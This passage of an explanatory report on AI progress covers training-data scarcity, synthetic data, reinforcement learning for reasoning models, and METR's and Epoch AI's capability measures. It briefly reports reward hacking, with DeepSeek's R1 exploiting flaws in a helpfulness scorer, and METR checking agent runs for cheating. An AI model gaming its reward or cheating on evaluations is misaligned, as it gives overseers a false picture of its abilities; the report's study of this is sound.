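A fivefold saving at full scale would delay the date by about two years at the faster growth rate and four at the slower. Nobody has shown such a saving at full scale. DeepSeek's dataset is 165,000 times larger than the one in the experiment, and the claim that the saving persists relies on extending a fitted curve. But the research is moving quickly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*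 (2026) reports a loss more than 0.15 lower than that of an earlier recipe for scarce data.

Developers can also make the model larger without adding text, which reduces only the model-size term in the scaling law. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the gains from as much as another hundredfold increase in compute, balanced between model size and text, before it levels off. The larger models would cost more to run.

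### Synthetic text and model collapse

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. The best-known objection to training on model-written text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, and found that rare material disappeared and the output became more uniform and less realistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this depends on discarding the human data, and found that the damage stayed within bounds when they added synthetic text to the human text.

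A toy case shows why. Suppose each generation only has to learn an average, from n samples produced by its predecessor, and that sampling gives each batch an error with variance σ²/n. If each new batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after k generations the variance is kσ²/n, which grows without limit. If each generation instead learns from every batch so far, including the original human one, then the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. The variance becomes

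(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never reaches 1.65σ²/n, however many generations follow.

In the same sum, the variance never drops below σ²/n, the error from the human data alone, so keeping the old text prevents collapse without teaching the model anything new. Useful synthetic text needs another source of information. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply it by rejecting wrong answers, and synthetic data has worked best in those fields. A stronger model can also supply it, except to whoever already has the best one. The developer of A.X K2, for instance, generated new text with open models better than its own.

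A more modest use is rephrasing, in which a model restates the facts in human-written text in different words, so the developer can train on them repeatedly without repeating the exact text. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described a test of this in its report on Kimi K2 (2025). A model trained for ten passes on the original text answered about 24% of factual questions correctly, compared with about 29% for a model trained for one pass on ten rephrased versions.

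The web now contains a good deal of machine-written text. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced pages when it built the training set for V4, citing the risk of model collapse, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes removing the output of weaker models and poor machine translation. The risk of collapse through carelessness therefore adds the expense of filtering more than it limits progress.

### Images, private text and paid work

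Other kinds of data are plentiful, but exponentially growing training sets would use them up quickly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion. Even if images and video were as useful for training a language model as the same amount of text, adding both to the indexed web would roughly quadruple the supply, which would last less than two more years at 2.4-fold growth a year. Social networks and messaging apps hold perhaps another quadrillion tokens each. Using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and rival companies control the text. A less obvious source is print that crawlers could not read well. Reflection ran PDF documents through text-recognition software on a large scale, and they became a large part of its training set.

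Paying people to write is far too expensive for pretraining. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At $200 billion, each trillion words would cost nearly $3 billion and cover only a few per cent of one of today's training runs.

Developers therefore buy smaller amounts of better material. OpenAI and Google were already racing to secure good sources, and sometimes paying for them, according to The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data could run out* (2024). DeepSeek says it uses licensed data as well as public text, though The Decoder notes that its V4 paper does not name the licensors. Demand for specialist data has grown fast. According to 姚's *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), Snorkel AI, which moved from selling labelling tools to selling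 finished data sets built with experts, tripled its valuation to more than $3.5 billion within a year while its revenue rose 18-fold.

Developers have shifted some of their effort from collecting text to creating tasks. In RL a model generates its own attempts, so they need problems with checkable results instead of more prose. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, 99 days after K3, without any new pretraining. Moonshot instead put more compute into RL across hundreds of fields, and the model's score on the index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to 55, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

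### Slower progress or dearer data

When the forecast window opened in 2026, no disclosed training set was near even the low estimate of the stock. But the largest disclosed sets have stayed at around 33 to 36 trillion tokens since 2025, while the old trend would have more than doubled them. This could mean that good text is already scarce, or that developers found better uses for their compute. Reflection's choices suggest that good text is somewhat scarce, at least for a developer with its resources.

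It is harder to find evidence that the shortage of text has made models less capable. Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic were still falling in late 2026. Reflection designed its small test runs to repeat data as often as the final run would, and the final model matched the performance predicted from them. Progress might have been faster with unlimited good text, which no experiment can rule out, but there is no visible slowdown that a shortage would explain. Text has clearly become more expensive, though. Developers once downloaded it for almost nothing, but now they need classifiers, text recognition, rephrasing, licences and paid experts to obtain it, and the price will rise further if the largest runs start growing again.

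## Reasoning models and the returns to reinforcement learning

Developers want tasks with checkable answers because of a training method that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong secondary-school students, GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

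### How a model learns to reason at length

DeepSeek started with V3, a pretrained model, and a set of problems in mathematics, programming and logic. At each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, showing its working before giving the result. A program marked the answers by comparing them with the known solution or, for code, by running tests. Neither a person nor another model judged the working. The training procedure then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, in which the model wrote about five million answers.

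An answer counts as good or bad only in comparison with the other answers to the same problem. If r is its mark, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the 16 marks) / (standard deviation of the 16 marks)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because the rewards don't differ. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, and problems at the right difficulty for it.

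The marking did not reward length, but the answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 training steps. Answers in which the model checked a step or tried another approach were presumably correct more often, so training made those habits more common. The AIME score of this experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run, the answers became longer and the score jumped.

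The method made it worthwhile to use more compute for both reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. The developer pays for RL once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

### What more compute bought

OpenAI published two charts with o1 showing that its AIME score rose fairly steadily each time RL compute or inference compute was multiplied. Inference compute had a starker effect in a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the human limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

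OpenAI (2025) increased RL compute about tenfold for o3, released in April 2025, and let the model reason for longer. It found that o3 outperformed o1 even at equal cost and latency, so longer reasoning can't explain the whole improvement.

Outside OpenAI, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how RL responds to compute. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

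R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For their best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of fits. With that value, a run has made a tenth of its gain at a third of C_mid and nine tenths at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement happens within a ninefold increase in compute.

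Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. But the ceiling applies only to a given model, data set and recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. A single RL run levels off, but a developer can then start another with a higher ceiling.

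It is hard to tell early on when that will happen. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were almost indistinguishable. When the team continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the rising line, while the run that also included programming problems flattened.

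### Ord's calculation

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that RL is a very inefficient use of compute. On the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added roughly half as many points, making it worth about a threefold increase in inference compute. RL would need about 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. OpenAI's o3 chart shows a similar slope for RL, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

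Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, and two earlier estimates found that 100 times more training compute helps about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. That is three tenfold increases in inference. RL needs twice as many for the same gain, so one GPT-sized jump would take a million times more RL compute. Ord estimated that this would use five years of the world's electricity for a model like Grok 4, whose RL compute, according to xAI, had already grown to about the size of its pretraining compute. Ord expected one or two more cheap jumps after GPT-5, after which further RL scaling would no longer be affordable.

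The factor of two between RL and inference is reasonably well supported, though it relies mostly on one company's results on one exam. The factor of a million is much shakier, because it combines several rough conversions and small errors in the exponents multiply. A commenter on the online version, *How well does RL scale*, guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, rather than Ord's three times. A GPT-sized jump would then require between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute, instead of a million times.

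The same commenter found a flaw in Ord's explanation, which linked the poor scaling to how little information RL provides. A long answer receives only one score, while pretraining gives feedback on every token. But a constant difference in efficiency, however large, only shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic chart and doesn't change its slope. Ord agreed, and the exchange produced a better candidate explanation. In DeepSeek's run, answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, and if scores rise with the logarithm of steps, the slope is halved. If this is right, developers could recover some of the loss by keeping answers short during training, although the results of Khatri and colleagues suggest that this would also lower the performance ceiling.

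Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts Ord's exchange rate but disputes its importance. It agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but argues that RL also makes tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. Ord largely accepts this but replies that the new abilities still depend on long, expensive outputs. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and few would pay a thousand dollars for answers that took a thousand times the compute.

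### Are the gains bought with longer answers?

Ord had already argued in an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that most of the recent gains came from longer outputs. Comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord found a modest improvement at equal length and a much larger one when the new model used about 30 times as many tokens. That is good evidence about the first reasoning models, but later ones also became more efficient. By Ord's own readings, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. A customer could therefore get the old result for less money or a better result for the same money.

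Total spending on the hardest tasks has still risen, partly because the tasks are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause from inference scaling. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour, and an AI does an hour's work for $5. If a newer model does ten hours' work for $50, it costs ten times as much per task but still 5% of what the engineer would. Ord's worry would be justified if the newer model cost $500, which is 50% of what the engineer would.

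Data on completed tasks mostly fit the $50 case. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* finds that the ratio of AI cost to human labour cost at each frontier model's time horizon has not risen from one model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. When the analysis capped AI spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, about $3 for that engineer's hour, time horizons still doubled roughly every three months. If progress depended on using ever more inference per hour of work, the cap should have slowed the trend a lot.

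Ord, by contrast, sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The underlying cost curves are rough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted in the comments on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that METR's curves come from cutting agents off early, so they probably understate what an agent built for a small budget could do. Redwood also allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used far more inference relative to human cost. Longer answers therefore explain much of the initial jump to reasoning models, but less of the progress since.

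### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Many researchers think that RL mainly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out the main evidence, which comes from giving the original model and its RL-trained version many attempts at each problem. The trained version solves more problems when attempts are few, but the original often catches up as the number of attempts grows. For example, if the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL might raise that rate to 90%, but a test that allows 1,024 attempts would show no gain.

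Cheng and colleagues usually saw this pattern when they trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems. First-attempt scores in mathematics rose, while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts often fell. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original Qwen model rarely solved, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The team also sorted Qwen's answers by strategy. After RL, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that RL produced new strategies, because a strategy the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers almost three times in four.

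Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control all of a model's training data and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it made correct moves that the model had almost never produced more likely, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

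For long tasks, the distinction matters less than it seems. On McAteer's 20-step task, raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 95% would raise the chance of finishing from about one in a million to about a third. So even if RL only made familiar steps reliable, it could let a model complete a task that it would not have completed in any practical number of retries.

Shen and colleagues also found that RL raised scores faster in models with more pretraining, and saw the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text. The best share of the total budget to spend on RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for one small chess model. Their models had at most a billion parameters, so these percentages may not carry over to frontier models. If the pattern holds for those models, pretraining and RL complement each other, and a forecast that holds the pretrained model fixed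 will underestimate the returns to RL.

### Tasks without an answer key

RL works best when a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for much valuable work. R1-Zero, trained only on checkable problems, was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek added a second model that scored answers for helpfulness, but used it in only the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. With more steps, R1 began to exploit flaws in the scorer instead of giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

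Training on checkable problems sometimes improves performance on other kinds of tasks. OpenAI's testers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. The benefits seemed broader with o3. In evaluations by outside experts, it made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and it was especially strong in programming, consulting and creative work. OpenAI changed more than the amount of RL between the two models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

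Controlled evidence is mixed on whether training in one field improves a model's performance in others. After identical training in mathematics, the scores of the Qwen and Gemma models in Cheng's experiments moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Developers can't count on such gains, which helps explain why Moonshot spread its RL for Kimi K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields. Each added field needs its own tasks and a way to grade the answers, so a shortage of good tasks could limit RL before a shortage of chips does.

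### A one-off burst of growth?

Even if RL keeps working, developers can't keep increasing RL compute as fast as they did at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument soon after o3's release. OpenAI had multiplied RL compute by ten between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. This was feasible because RL was still a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining, well below Epoch's earlier estimate of about 20% for R1. The table shows how another tenfold increase in RL compute would change total training compute, counting pretraining as 1.

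| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5× |

If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would rise from 3.75% of pretraining compute to match it in about six months. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch thought this point might arrive within a year and that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

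The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a forecast from early 2026 gave dates for the slowdown it implies. Growth in time horizons had sped up from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to roughly tenfold, and the forecast was that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. So far it has not slowed. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027, and one that began in the autumn would hardly show yet, because a doubling time averages over many models.

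The forecast may have been wrong about how compute translates into capability. Slower growth in RL compute means slower progress only if each unit of RL compute keeps producing the same improvement, and both the chess experiments and the work of Khatri and colleagues suggest that it produces more with a better pretrained model or a better training recipe. Pretraining runs also began to grow again in 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. Alternatively, RL may not yet have reached the share of training compute at which the argument applies, which outsiders can't easily check because the leading developers rarely publish their RL compute.

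## METR's time horizons and the overall rate of progress

Developers keep their RL budgets secret, but outsiders can still test the resulting models. METR has compiled the best-known record of such tests. Its chart of time horizons has become the standard evidence that capability is still rising fast, so skeptics tend to criticize the chart.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable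 human times, METR mostly uses experts' estimates. These professionals start with no knowledge of the code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer and probably less for somebody who knows the project.

METR then puts the model in a harness, runs the agent six times on each task, and checks the runs for cheating. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

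p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%.

According to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a slope parameter k of about 0.8, which means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and GPT-5 should still complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task near that length.

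The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A job within the horizon may also be unsafe to hand over, though people read the horizon that way too. A researcher who helped write METR's original paper points out in a January 2026 note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

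### From one hour to 27 hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models tested by November 2026 | 2026 | up to 27 hours |

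METR published the first of these figures in March 2025. The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on a new and harder set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The first and last values in the series imply a slower pace of one doubling every 4.2 months. The time horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 hours, or about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 47 hours.

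Part of the difference is a matter of dates, because METR plots a model at its release and not at the publication of its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025. If the 27 hours belongs to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, the interval shrinks to a little over 18 months and the doubling time to 3.9. (Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names Astra among the models with the longest horizons, but does not link it to that exact figure.)

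The larger reason is that a fitted trend uses all the models in its window, whereas the endpoint calculation depends on two very uncertain measurements. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 27-hour figure is off by a factor of two either way, the endpoint method gives a doubling time anywhere from 3.5 to 5.3 months. Other pairs of rows in the table give more extreme results, which could be used to argue for either an explosion or a slowdown. The doubling time is less than two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came ten weeks later, and about eight months from Opus 4.6 to the November result.

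The estimated doubling time also depends on the period measured. In its January update of the task suite, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days.

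These rates are less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the horizons are. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, though it is often based on a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that affects all models alike doesn't change the trend's slope, but one that grows with task length would. For instance, METR might have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. According to the January METR note, most of the longer tasks had only estimated times, so METR could also have misjudged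 how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

One organisation's task set could have peculiarities of its own, so it helps to look at measures that combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with item response theory, the method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

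C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a equal to 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. Epoch AI starts with only a large table of scores and finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce it. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

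METR's curve uses the same equation, with the logarithm of the time horizon as capability and the logarithm of the time a task takes people as difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from models' scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) asked whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, the fastest. To avoid favoring curves that fit past data but predict poorly, Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

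On three of the four measures, an accelerating trend predicted progress better than a single straight line. The best predictor overall used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. The time horizons were on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, so acceleration on that measure means growth faster than exponential.

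A single trend line fit the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. The result fits the explanation that the speed-up elsewhere came from RL on checkable tasks with tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

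Epoch did not test an S-shaped curve, which is the shape a plateau would follow. Of the eight candidates it did test, only the two made of separate straight segments could show a slowdown. METR defends a similar omission by arguing that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the test compares steady progress with accelerating progress and can't show how close a ceiling might be.

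### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Developers release only some of their models, and only after a delay. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index on which GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were near 1.3 or 3.

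The estimate depends on which models METR counts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that including recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The data for public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

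METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work, but called that estimate very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts it into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If so, Anthropic has been getting more capability from its compute than it would have on the old trend, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the overall returns to AI development are collapsing.

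METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so readers can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public case therefore consists mainly of the index, whose estimates all show progress speeding up, from barely faster to almost three times as fast.

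Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two reports can both be right, since they describe different companies with different indexes, and a 1.4-fold speed-up across the industry is consistent with a speed-up near 2-fold at one firm and almost none at another. Google's position became less clear in late November, when The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The steady progress Google described in October would still not amount to a plateau.

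### When tests run out of hard questions

The ECI formula shows how much a model can improve while its score on a nearly saturated test barely changes. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and its capability then rises one unit at a time.

| Units above the test's difficulty | Score | Gain on previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
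| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

A chart of those scores flattens even though the model improves by the same amount each time. The index avoids this problem by giving more weight to harder tests as models approach the maximum score on easier ones, but it depends on people continuing to write harder tests.

METR has also run short of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. A time horizon has no maximum score, but finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks on which it fails. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind its early horizons took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Longer tasks take many hours of human work to calibrate. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting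 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one expert's working time. The time required is likely to rise with the horizon, so the record may have more gaps even if models keep improving at the expected rate.

### A scale without equal units

METR's chart curves upwards, while the ECI rises in closer to a straight line. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units. AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, so the data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

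Lewis points out that if hours of time horizon were equal units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about seven hours in ten weeks, would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that. Counting doublings makes the step look smaller, but that is also a convention. The ECI's convention is its choice of curve, σ, whose shape makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit. Other curves can fit the scores about as well.

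*How to game the METR plot* takes a related objection further, arguing that METR's method produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart almost automatically. If each additional solved task multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, a slow, steady increase in the number of solved tasks will look exponential. This is a fair point about the line's shape, but the line would still go flat if models stopped solving additional tasks.

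*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) measured how uneven the scale is by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time was close to a straight line. All the horizons in the table above are longer than 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't account for the growth since March 2025.

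Lewis's more serious argument is that the ECI could keep rising in a straight line even if capability were plateauing. Benchmark makers design new tests to separate current models, so each new test could measure finer differences over a narrower range. Distinguishing this from real progress requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, which is only roughly true. On this view, the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and METR's horizons could come from a shared flaw in measurement. METR's use of human times offers some protection, since a 27-hour task takes a person 27 hours whatever the models can do. But some of the problem remains, because METR also picks tasks that it expects models to manage within a year or two.

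Human working time is a unit that people already understand, and METR has tried using it more directly, by measuring hours saved instead of calculating them with a formula. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. But the pilot covered only one task, which had a checkable answer, and it didn't compare either model with a person working alone.

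### Work that a program cannot check

The best-supported objection is that all these measures are weighted towards tasks with checkable answers. RL also works best on those tasks, so developers have trained hardest on the kind of work the measures cover. METR conceded in its January note that any automatically graded task can become training material, which makes it very hard to build tests from such tasks that don't overstate ability in real use.

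METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

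Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led the ECI. The gap was already present in METR's original paper, where Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. Messy tasks have features of ordinary work, such as unclear goals.

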